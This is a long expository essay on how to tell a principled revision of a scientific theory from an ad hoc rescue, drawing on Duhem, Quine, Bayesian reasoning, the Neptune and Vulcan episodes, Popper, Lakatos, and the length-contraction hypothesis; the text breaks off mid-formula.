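# Ad Hoc Hypotheses: Telling a Principled Revision of a Theory from a Rescue

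## Why can a theory almost always be kept after a failed prediction?

In the philosophy of science, an ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption that someone adds to a theory to protect it from evidence that would otherwise count against it. Calling a hypothesis ad hoc is usually a criticism, yet scientists change their assumptions after failed predictions all the time. Some of those changes have led to discoveries, and others only delayed the theory's rejection. How to tell the good changes from the bad became a central question for philosophers of science in the mid-twentieth century, largely because of Karl Popper, who held that a theory counts as scientific only if observations could refute it. The question also applies to anyone who meets evidence against a belief and looks for a way to keep it, whether the belief concerns the orbit of a planet or the goodness of God.

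The difficulty starts with how people derive predictions. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, gives the example of someone who falls ill after taking a medicine they thought safe. Suppose Anna starts a new medicine that she thinks is safe for her, meaning that it will not cause an allergic reaction, and within the week she has a rash on both arms. The core theory, or T, is that the medicine is safe for her. T alone doesn't predict whether she will get a rash, because a rash can also come from a detergent, a virus or prawns. To predict "no rash", she must also assume that nothing else that week would give her one. An assumption needed to get a testable prediction from the core theory is called an auxiliary hypothesis, or A. The rash is the unwelcome evidence, or E.

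An auxiliary hypothesis may describe background conditions or connect an instrument's reading with the thing it measures, but it may also be a large theory. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that whether a hypothesis is auxiliary depends on which claim someone is testing. When astronomers test a theory about dark matter by using general relativity to calculate how far massive dark objects would bend starlight, general relativity is the auxiliary and the dark matter theory is the core.

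### What a failed prediction proves

The logic is short:

If T and A are both true, then not-E.
E.
Therefore T and A are not both true.

Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. It is valid, but it shows only that at least one of T and A is false. Anna has learned that she made a mistake somewhere, but not that the medicine is to blame.

In real science the set of assumptions is much longer. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, lists what goes into calculating a planet's orbit in Newton's physics. Besides the three laws of motion and the law of gravity, the astronomer assumes that only gravity acts on the planets, that their pull on one another is weak compared with the sun's, that the sun is far heavier than any of them, "and so on". If the planet turns up in the wrong place, any of these laws or assumptions could be the false one.

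Gillies also explains why a theory can't always be kept. Some claims need almost no other assumptions to conflict with observation. Kepler's first law says that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a long run of observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute it. Similarly, if Anna's theory had been that nobody who takes this medicine ever gets a rash, for any reason, she couldn't save it by blaming prawns and would have to deny that she had a rash.

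The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general argument at the start of the twentieth century. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* begins from the fact that physicists need theory even to read their instruments. In one of his examples, from optics, F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He looked for the bands, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could accept Wiener's result and still keep Neumann's proposition by tying brightness to the average potential energy instead.

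Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was in the position of a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to work out where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole patient.

When logic and experiment together do not settle whether to keep a theory, Duhem's answer is to rely on "good sense". He imagines one physicist who keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections, and another who rejects them. He holds that neither is being illogical, though one may be unreasonable. For example, Jean-Baptiste Biot made one correction after another to defend the theory that light consists of particles, until Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the opposite of what that theory implied. Biot then gave up. In Duhem's view, logic did not force him to, but holding out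 longer would have shown a lack of good sense. This answer is not very helpful because, as Duhem admits, good sense is vague and both camps in a dispute will claim to have it. Much of the later work on ad hoc hypotheses is an attempt to replace good sense with a criterion that both sides can check.

Duhem was writing about physics, and about the group of theories that a physicist uses in an experiment. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that experience tests all our beliefs together, including mathematics and logic. He writes that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. We could dismiss a conflicting observation as a hallucination, or even amend the laws of logic. Conversely, no statement is safe from revision. In practice, he thought, we prefer simplicity and try to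 disturb our existing beliefs as little as possible.

People often treat two claims of different strength as a single "Duhem-Quine thesis". Duhem claims that a failed prediction leaves open where the error lies, while Quine makes the stronger claim that we can keep whichever statement we like. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's claim does not imply that one could always save any hypothesis by adjustments elsewhere. This seems right, because if one of ten assumptions is false, it does not follow that each of the other nine has a believable substitute. Avoiding contradiction is a very weak requirement, since any core theory that does not contradict the evidence on its own can meet it with a suitable extra assumption. Anna, for example, can always assume "if the medicine is safe, I get a rash this week", which together with T implies exactly what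 happened, though nobody would believe that assumption.

### The possible responses

Anna has roughly five options.

1. Doubt the observation. Perhaps the marks are insect bites.
2. Replace an auxiliary. She drops the assumption that nothing else could have caused a rash and adopts a new one, A*: the prawns she ate on Tuesday did it.
3. Restrict the theory. The medicine is safe for her except when she drinks alcohol with it.
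4. Change the core. The medicine is not safe for her.
5. Leave the anomaly open. She writes down the date, changes nothing, and waits to see whether it happens again.

Leaving an anomaly open is ordinary scientific practice. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists treat most mismatches between theory and observation as puzzles to solve within the theory. Merritt (2017), in *Cosmology and convention*, lists several such mismatches in current cosmology that have lasted long enough to acquire names, including the "lithium problem" and the "missing satellites problem". Textbooks rarely present them as refutations.

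Restricting a theory can be good or bad. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (Smid, 2022) discusses Hooke's law, according to which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Springs stop obeying the law beyond a certain point, and recognizing this exception added knowledge that bridge designers need. A restriction on the theory that all bread nourishes can be less informative. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One could amend the theory to "all bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". Smid notes that this exception is true and that any acceptable theory has to allow for it. But it doesn't explain what was wrong with the bread, whereas "except bread that contains ergot, which is a poison" would offer an explanation.

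Popper drew up a similar but more critical list of what he called "conventionalist stratagems". As Merritt lists them, a scientist can introduce an ad hoc hypothesis, alter the definitions, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the ability of the theoretician who has not yet found a way to fit the result into the theory. Popper conceded that logic does not rule out any of these, but proposed that scientists decide not to use them. He welcomed new auxiliary hypotheses that make a theory easier to test.

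### Neither a ban nor a free licence

Banning all revisions to auxiliaries would be a mistake. It would mean always blaming the core theory for a failed prediction, and nothing in the logic supports that. It would have prevented the discovery of Neptune, which two astronomers inferred by keeping Newton's theory and positing another planet. And since working theories nearly always have some unsolved anomaly, a strict ban would leave us with hardly any theories. Researchers do not seem to want such a ban. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers. Most thought ad hoc hypotheses less than ideal, but only a minority rejected their use outright.

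The opposite policy is to allow every revision without penalty. We need degrees of belief, not just true and false, to see exactly what goes wrong with it.

The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before we take a given piece of evidence into account, and its posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them. In odds form it reads:

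P(T|E) / P(not-T|E) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(E|T) / P(E|not-T)]

P(E|T) is the probability of E given T. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose Anna starts out 95 per cent confident that the medicine is safe for her, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that her chance of a rash that week is 2 per cent if the medicine is safe and 40 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.40, or 1 to 20, so after the rash her odds are 19 × 1/20 = 0.95 to 1, a probability of about 49 per cent. She should be much less confident than she was, though T is far from refuted. The auxiliaries enter this calculation through the 2 per cent, which is the chance that some other cause gives her a rash although the medicine is harmless.

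With the same numbers, a week without a rash would have raised her confidence from 95 to about 97 per cent. The two movements depend on each other, because the prior has to equal the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

P(T) = P(T|E) × P(E) + P(T|not-E) × P(not-E)

If someone answers every rash with "something else must have caused it" and never loses confidence in the medicine, then for them P(T|E) equals P(T). By the equation, P(T|not-E) must also equal P(T), as long as both outcomes are possible. Even a year without a rash then gives them no reason to think the medicine safe. In general, someone who lets no result count against a theory cannot count any result in its favour.

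Probabilities also somewhat weaken Duhem's argument, because the same evidence can bear very differently on a theory and on an auxiliary assumption. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, imagines a tuberculosis test that comes from one of two companies, each of which has tried its kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without. On the more accurate kit, the probability of a positive result is 997 in 1,000 for a sick patient and 2 in 1,000 for a healthy one; on the other kit, the figures are 990 and 5. We assume that the patient is healthy and that we have the more accurate kit, so we predict a negative result, but the test comes back positive. This result favours "sick" over "healthy" by about 499 to 1 on the better kit and by 198 to 1 on the other. It is much weaker evidence about which kit we used, favouring the better one by 997 to 990 if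 the patient is sick and the worse one by 5 to 2 if the patient is healthy.

Sober's example works because the error rates are known and the alternatives are few. He doubts that the method extends to Newton, because it is hard to find any objective meaning in the probability of Newton's theory given that there are seven planets. He doesn't think personal degrees of belief help either, since they give other people no reason to agree. Wilcox and Strevens are willing to use such degrees of belief. This disagreement matters for any attempt to calculate whether a revision is ad hoc.

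### Motive, merit and the word "ad hoc"

Anna may blame the prawns because she badly wants to stay on the medicine, but her motive has no bearing on whether prawns give her rashes. How far the rash should lower her confidence in the medicine depends on what she knows. Suppose she knew before the rash appeared that she had eaten prawns and that they give her a rash half the time. Then the likelihood of a rash is about 50 per cent if the medicine is safe and about 70 per cent if it is not (assuming the two causes act independently), and her confidence in the medicine falls only from 95 to about 93 per cent. If instead she has no idea what was in Tuesday's dinner and merely thinks of prawns afterwards, the thought gives her no reason to be more confident in the medicine, because the 2 per cent already included the possibility of an unnoticed allergen.

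In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler criticizes the everyday notion of an ad hoc hypothesis as one introduced solely to save a theory. He objects that it describes why people propose such hypotheses but not what is wrong with believing them. Strevens gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that giant comets passing close to the earth caused the miracles of the Bible. When asked why there were no reports of worldwide upheaval, Velikovsky proposed that humanity had repressed the memory. His proposal was self-serving, but so was the proposal of a new planet to save Newton's theory, which Strevens also discusses.

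Some of the disagreement in this literature is only about words. "Ad hoc" is Latin for "to this", and Smid notes that it has a pejorative and a non-pejorative meaning. Wilcox uses it as a criticism, for an auxiliary that someone picks to save a theory but that fails to save it. In the critical sense, a hypothesis is ad hoc when people adopt it without adequate reason to protect a theory from unwelcome evidence. A rescue is then a revision whose only merit is that it keeps the core theory consistent with the evidence, and a principled revision is one that has reasons beyond the wish to keep the theory. Strevens uses both "ad hoc" and "rescue" neutrally. He calls any adjustment of the auxiliaries after a failure "ad hoc reasoning", and a rescue may be "glorious" or "desperate". Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, also uses "ad hoc" neutrally when he argues that people who fall back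 on ad hoc auxiliaries can be perfectly rational in holding on to a belief, which would be close to a contradiction in the critical sense.

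## Why did the same move succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury?

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found a planet straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory, and both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter was pulling on it. He was right about Uranus in 1846, when observers found Neptune, but his 1859 proposal for Mercury was wrong, and explaining that planet's motion took a new theory of gravity. In both cases Le Verrier kept the core theory, Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and replaced the auxiliary hypothesis that astronomers already knew of every body massive enough to noticeably affect the planet's motion.

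### Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Other astronomers had recorded it 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star, so there was a long run of positions for checking a calculated orbit. According to Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, Alexis Bouvard could not fit the old and new positions to the same orbit when he drew up tables of the planet's motion, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observers and used only the new positions, but Uranus soon began to drift from the path his tables predicted.

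According to the English mathematician John Adams, in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*, the tables for Uranus were wrong by more than two arcminutes by 1846. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree. Two arcminutes is only about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon, but astronomers could measure positions much more accurately than that. Some of the error came from faults in the tables, but after Adams corrected these, a discrepancy of 66.6 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) remained for 1840.

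Astronomers considered several explanations besides bad observations. A comet might have hit Uranus around 1781, but that would have changed its orbit once, and the orbit seemed to keep changing. A thin medium in space might be slowing the planet, or a large unseen moon might be pulling on it, but neither fitted the positions recorded over more than a century. The law of gravity might be slightly different so far from the Sun, or there might be another planet farther out.

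Le Verrier called changing the law of gravity "a last resource", to be used only after every other cause had failed. His reason, quoted by Laskar (2017) in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, was that people had blamed the law for unexplained irregularities before and closer study had always proved them wrong. Adams gave the same reason. The auxiliary assumption that nothing beyond Uranus affected the planet also had little support. Bamford, in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, points out that astronomers knew very little about that region and had made the assumption mainly because it was convenient. It was therefore rational to suspect this assumption before suspecting the law of gravity, a judgment that Strevens reconstructs in terms of probabilities.

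### From the errors to a planet

Astronomers usually start with a planet's mass and orbit and calculate how far it pulls its neighbours off course. Adams and Le Verrier, working independently, had to do the reverse and infer an unseen planet's mass and orbit from the deviations of Uranus. This was difficult because a heavy planet far away can have much the same effect as a lighter one nearby. Nobody knew what orbit Uranus would follow if undisturbed, either, because the orbit in the tables came from positions that the unseen planet had already affected.

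They dealt with the first difficulty by guessing the distance. They based the guess on the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern that fitted the planets then known fairly well and put the next one about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. The rule had no theoretical basis, but they needed an initial value. They dealt with the second difficulty by working out the new planet's orbit and the corrections to Uranus's orbit together.

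In *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus*, Adams sorted the modern observations into three-year groups, which gave him 21 equations, and used the older observations as well. Each equation set the error in Uranus's calculated position at some date equal to the combined effect of the unknown planet and of corrections to Uranus's own orbit. He then applied least squares, which finds the values that make the sum of the squared leftover errors as small as possible. No error larger than 2.35 arcseconds remained for the years after 1771 and up to 1840, but the errors then grew again, to about 12 arcseconds in 1845. The fit improved when he repeated the calculation with a slightly smaller orbit for the unknown planet, and he correctly concluded that the planet must be nearer than he had assumed.

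Adams sent his results to two leading English astronomers in the autumn of 1845 but published nothing until after the discovery. Le Verrier announced a position on 1 June 1846 and a full orbit and mass on 31 August. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, asking him to look for the planet. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They first tried to spot the planet by its disc and failed, then compared the stars one by one with a new chart until they found one that was not on it. By the following night it had moved, so it was not a star. Galle had found it 52 arcminutes from the place Le Verrier had predicted, less than two widths of the full Moon.

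The predicted orbits and masses were much less accurate, as the figures that Krajnović collects show:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Years per orbit | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Mass (Sun's = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.0000515 |

Le Verrier had stated that Neptune's mean distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units, but the true value is well outside those limits. He had also estimated its mass at about twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". In Paris, Jacques Babinet argued that the planet Galle found was not the one Le Verrier had calculated, and he proposed another planet, Hyperion, to account for the difference between the two.

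Le Verrier had a good answer. He had put Neptune somewhat too far away and made it somewhat too heavy, and the two errors largely cancelled. No other error could have offset a wrong direction this way. Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between about 1812 and 1842, so the discrepancies in Uranus's motion showed where Neptune was in those years but rather little about the rest of its orbit. At the time of the discovery, his elongated orbit put Neptune at about 33 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, not far from where it really was. After working out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, even Peirce accepted that the planet could account for the movements of Uranus. The sighting was therefore very good evidence for a massive body in the predicted direction, but it did not confirm the rest of the calculated orbit.

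### Did astronomers think the new planet was ad hoc?

Schindler reports that the philosopher Jarrett Leplin argued in 1982 that there is no evidence that astronomers of the time regarded the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc, or as bad method of any kind, even before Galle saw the planet. If Leplin is right, the hypothesis was not ad hoc in the critical sense even before the sighting, so introducing a hypothesis to save a theory is not enough to make it ad hoc in that sense.

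The historical record seems to support him. Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science who lived through the episode, reports that by 1834 two astronomers had suggested that there might be a body beyond Uranus. In a note he wrote before the sighting, Whewell presents an outer planet as a serious explanation and gives its predicted longitude.

Le Verrier complained in 1848 that hardly anyone had accepted his result when he announced it, and that people had thought it mad to deduce a planet's position from such a small disturbance. But they were doubting whether anyone could do the calculation, not objecting that a new planet was an excuse to save Newton's theory. In *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, Worrall (2003) calls the new-planet hypothesis ad hoc, but he uses the term neutrally for a hypothesis introduced to solve a particular problem, so he need not disagree with Leplin.

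### Mercury

Le Verrier had studied Mercury before he turned to Uranus, and he later went back to it. Mercury sometimes passes in front of the Sun as seen from the Earth, and the times of these transits show precisely where the planet is. He had timings for 21 transits from 1697 to 1848. His calculations missed some by several minutes, and he could not believe that experienced astronomers had made errors that large.

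A single change removed the errors. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves too. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move the perihelion by about 527 arcseconds a century. When he added another 38, the calculated transits agreed with the observed ones to within a second. The excess was real, though it was only about a hundredth of a degree per century. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work in 1882 with better data and raised the figure to 42.95 arcseconds, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Estimates continued to vary slightly. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) gives another of Newcomb's values as 41.24 and a later one by Clemence as 43.03.

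Le Verrier first considered a cause among the known planets. The 38 arcseconds would disappear if Venus were a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, but a heavier Venus would also change the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than the observations allowed. That left some unknown influence, and he suggested matter between Mercury and the Sun.

In 1859 Le Verrier thought a ring of small bodies was more likely than a single planet to be causing the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, report his reasoning. At about a sixth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, a planet would need roughly Mercury's mass and would outshine Mercury, so someone would surely have noticed it during a total eclipse or as it crossed the Sun. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) supports him with a modern calculation. The planet that would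 best explain the advance has 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have been able to see it since antiquity. Le Verrier preferred the ring from the start, rather than adopting it after searches for a planet had failed.

Le Verrier changed his mind because of a letter from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer. Lescarbault wrote in December 1859 that he had watched a small round body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, questioned him, examined his instruments and went away convinced. He calculated an orbit for the body and named it Vulcan. But another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, said that he had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same time and had seen nothing unusual. Vulcan's mass, usually given as one-seventeenth of Mercury's, was also too small to produce the 38 arcseconds, as the 2022 calculation confirms.

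Other people had reported unknown bodies crossing the Sun. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of such reports from 1761 to 1865. Total eclipses offered a better test, because the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. Observers looked for Vulcan during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 but did not find it.

On 29 July 1878, James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, saw two reddish stars near the eclipsed Sun from Wyoming and was sure that at least one was unknown. Lewis Swift, in Denver, also reported an unknown star. But after both men corrected their measurements, their positions did not match. Their sightings could all be new planets only if there were four of them, and it was more likely that there were none. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two known stars in the constellation Cancer. Watson had marked the positions hurriedly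 in poor light, using a pencil and cardboard circles, and Peters thought he had greatly overestimated his accuracy. Most astronomers came to agree with Peters.

The Lick Observatory in California built special cameras to look for planets inside Mercury's orbit. Cloud or dust spoiled much of the work in 1901 and 1905. In 1908, on an island in the Pacific, the cameras recorded 300 stars, some far too faint for the naked eye, and the astronomers identified all of them as known stars.

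### From dust to Einstein

By then, astronomers had tried other explanations. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing Newton's law of gravity, the option Le Verrier had wanted to leave until last. In Newton's law, the force falls off as the distance raised to the power 2. Hall replaced the 2 with 2.00000016.

If the exponent is slightly more than 2, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances on each revolution by about 180 degrees times the difference from 2. With Hall's exponent, the advance is 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury, which goes round the Sun about 415 times in that period. But if this is the law of gravity, it has to apply to the Moon too. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the closest point of its orbit should advance by roughly an extra 139 arcseconds a century. According to Sheehan and Misch, astronomers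 realized almost at once that the Moon's motion was inconsistent with this.

The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger kept Newton's law unchanged and proposed clouds of fine particles around the Sun. His evidence was the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the night sky that such particles might cause. Newcomb thought this could save Newton's law. Sheehan and Misch are less impressed and describe it as an attempt to "whisk the problem under the carpet". I think Seeliger's particles were more testable than an undetectable planet, because dust reflects light and pulls on planets besides Mercury. But observers could no longer refute the proposal by failing to see a planet during an eclipse.

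Mercury's unexplained advance, unlike the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, came from a fault in the law of gravity. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the advance from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, in which matter curves space and time. He got 43 arcseconds a century on top of what the other planets cause. Although he had been trying to explain Mercury since at least 1907, general relativity has no exponent or quantity of dust that can be set to make Mercury come out right, so the result supports it more than it would an adjustable rival. The theory also predicts smaller advances, 8.62 arcseconds a century for Venus and 3.84 for the Earth, and later observations confirmed both.

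### Judging the proposals without the outcome

The move succeeded for Uranus because there was a planet beyond it, and failed for Mercury because there was none inside its orbit. The outcome shows which proposal was true, but not which was reasonable, because nobody knew it when the proposals were made. If Le Verrier's 1846 proposal was reasonable only because Neptune existed, Galle could not have known whether there was any reason to look for the planet until he had looked.

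Given what astronomers knew in 1859, matter near the Sun was about as good a proposal as the outer planet had been. They again had a well-tested theory, a small, well-measured discrepancy, and a poorly explored region that they could search. In a 2015 interview with National Geographic, Tom Levenson, who has written a history of the search, says that Vulcan made complete sense within Newton's theory. Neptune had, if anything, strengthened the case for trying the same thing again. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* recounts that the director of the Berlin Observatory told Le Verrier his discovery was the most outstanding proof of universal gravitation imaginable. But a planet near the Sun should already have been conspicuous, whereas one beyond Uranus could easily have passed for a faint star. This was a real weakness in the case for Vulcan, though much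 less of one for the ring of small bodies.

It is more useful to compare the people who went on defending Vulcan with those who stopped. Before he went to Wyoming, Watson had looked for Vulcan crossing the Sun on dates that Le Verrier had predicted, and had not found it. In Wyoming he saw two objects and took one of them to be a known star. When his corrected measurements no longer fitted that star, he announced that the object must be a second new planet. He then spent the last year of his life, and several thousand dollars of his own, on an underground observatory from which he hoped to see Vulcan in daylight. He died in 1880, before it was ready. His successor, Edward Holden, finished the observatory, but nobody ever saw a star from it.

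Holden searched for Vulcan himself during the eclipse of 1883. He found nothing, and declared it settled that the planet did not exist and that future expeditions need not use a telescope to look for it. William Campbell, who directed the Lick searches, already doubted that Vulcan existed, but he kept sending out cameras until one expedition had weather clear enough for a failure to find the planet to count as evidence against it. After 1908 he considered the search closed. Neither man could explain Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, but they didn't need an explanation to give up Vulcan.

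## Must a good revision predict something new?

Other astronomers could check Le Verrier's proposals about Uranus and Mercury by looking. Popper used this kind of testability to separate acceptable revisions from ad hoc ones. Merritt quotes his rule from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system more testable. A theory is more testable, or falsifiable, in Popper's sense if more possible observations would contradict it.

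The rule exists because explaining the unwelcome evidence is too easy. People design a replacement auxiliary to explain E, so it will explain E whether it is true or false, and they need other evidence to find out which. In *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, Bamford discusses Popper's example of someone who says that the sea is rough because the god Neptune is angry and, when asked for evidence of the anger, points to the rough sea. Anna's hypothesis, by contrast, is independently testable, which means that it has checkable consequences other than the evidence she introduced it to explain. If prawns gave her the rash, they will probably give her another one after she has stopped taking the medicine, so she can test the hypothesis by eating some then.

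Popper's wording leaves it unclear what the new system should be more testable than. Merritt takes him to be comparing the theory plus the new auxiliary with the theory alone. But adding an assumption to a theory never removes any of its consequences, so on this reading no auxiliary could make the system less testable. It makes more sense to compare the new system, T with A*, to the old one, T with A.

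### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who was Popper's colleague in London, developed the rule in a paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He thought we should judge a series of theories, each revising the one before to deal with some anomaly, rather than a single theory on its own. He called a series progressive if each new version predicts a novel fact and at least some of these predictions are confirmed, and degenerating otherwise. A novel fact, for Lakatos, is one that was improbable or even impossible given what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will also be white has not predicted a novel fact.

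Scientists usually produce such a series by working on what Lakatos called a research programme. It has a "hard core" of claims they agree not to blame for failed predictions, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. Instead, they change the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around the core. A good programme also has a "positive heuristic", a plan for building the belt. Newton began with a single planet circling a fixed Sun, then let the Sun move, then added more planets and their pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false and roughly how he would improve them.

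Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a revision can be ad hoc, and he considered all of them faults:

1. It predicts nothing new. His example is Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the theories Galileo wanted to improve on had not already ruled out.
2. It makes new predictions, but observers have confirmed none of them. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that the total energy stays constant only on average, and not in every single collision between light and an electron. All the new predictions of their theory failed.
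3. It has no connection with the programme's guiding ideas, even if it makes new predictions and some of them are correct. In 1900 Max Planck published a formula that matched the measured radiation from hot bodies before he had any theory to explain it. Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his time was a patchwork of such adjustments.

A programme can have a unifying plan and still degenerate. Lakatos accused Marxists of explaining each unexpected event only after it had happened, and asked what novel fact Marxism had predicted since 1917.

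Lakatos was more lenient than Popper about timing. He required every revision to predict something new, but the predictions needed to succeed only now and then, because a good programme may first go through a long run of apparent refutations. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so that every element's atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. Prout's defenders could reply that the chemists' purified chlorine was not a single substance, but for decades nobody knew how to separate it any further. In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with about three of weight 35 for every one of weight 37. The average is (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5. Prout was not entirely right, since atoms also contain neutrons, but the apparent refutation rested on the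 false auxiliary assumption that purified chlorine contained only one kind of atom.

Anyone who had applied Popper's rule strictly in 1860 would probably have told Prout's defenders to give up. Lakatos's version avoids this, but it gives little guidance to people who have to decide before the outcome is known. Lakatos accepted this limitation and held that nobody can judge instantly whether a programme deserves to survive.

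### The contraction hypothesis

Popper took his example of a hypothesis with no independent test from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light is a wave in the ether, a medium that fills all of space. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should be moving through the ether, and light should take slightly longer to cover a given distance in some directions than in others.

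In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this difference. A half-silvered mirror split a beam of light in two, and each half travelled to a mirror and back along one of two arms set at right angles. When the halves met again they formed a pattern of light and dark bands, which would shift if one half began to arrive earlier or later relative to the other. The apparatus stood on a stone slab floating in mercury, so Michelson and Morley could turn it smoothly and watch the bands.

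The prediction is easiest to follow at an impossibly high speed, so suppose the apparatus moves through the ether at 0.6 times the speed of light and each arm is one light-second long. In the arm along the direction of motion, the light first has to catch up with a mirror that is moving away from it. It gains 0.4 light-seconds on the mirror each second, so it takes 2.5 seconds to reach it. The return takes only 0.625 seconds because the apparatus is moving towards the light, so the round trip takes 3.125 seconds. In the other arm, the light has to travel at a slant to keep up with the apparatus. By Pythagoras' theorem, it moves along that arm at 0.8 times its full speed, so the round trip takes 2.5 seconds.

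In general, for an arm of length L, a speed v through the ether and a speed of light c, the times are:

Along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
Across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The Earth's orbital speed is only a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the real difference would be tiny. But Michelson and Morley used extra mirrors to lengthen each path to about 11 metres, and they calculated that turning the apparatus should shift the pattern by 0.4 of the distance between neighbouring bands. The shift they found was less than a twentieth of the predicted shift, and probably less than a fortieth.

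George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that motion through the ether changes the dimensions of solid bodies. In the usual version of the hypothesis, a body whose length at rest is L shrinks in the direction of its motion to

L' = L√(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.6 times the speed of light, the factor is 0.8. The forward-pointing arm is 0.8 light-seconds long, and the light's round trip takes 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5 seconds, the same as in the other arm. At the Earth's orbital speed, the contraction would take about 6 centimetres off the diameter of the Earth. Nobody could measure this contraction with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too.

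The core theory here is the ether theory of light, and the contraction hypothesis replaced the auxiliary assumption that bodies keep their length when they move. Lorentz argued that motion through the ether should alter electrical forces, and that if the forces between molecules change in the same way, a moving body will shrink by the right amount. But, as Schindler recounts, Lorentz admitted in 1895 that he had no reason to assume this about molecules, and that the hypothesis might at first seem far-fetched. Michelson had hoped to save the ether, but he found the hypothesis "rather artificial". After Henri Poincaré's criticism in 1900, Lorentz agreed that "inventing special hypotheses for each new experimental result is somewhat artificial". In 1915 Einstein called it highly unsatisfactory to deal with negative results through hypotheses contrived ad hoc.

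### A test that Popper had missed

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that the contraction hypothesis did have a further test, and that two American physicists, Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike, had carried it out in 1932. Their apparatus resembled Michelson and Morley's, but its arms had different lengths. If bodies contract and nothing else changes, the light's round trip takes (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) in either arm, where L is that arm's length at rest. For arms of lengths L₁ and L₂, the difference between the two times is

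2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

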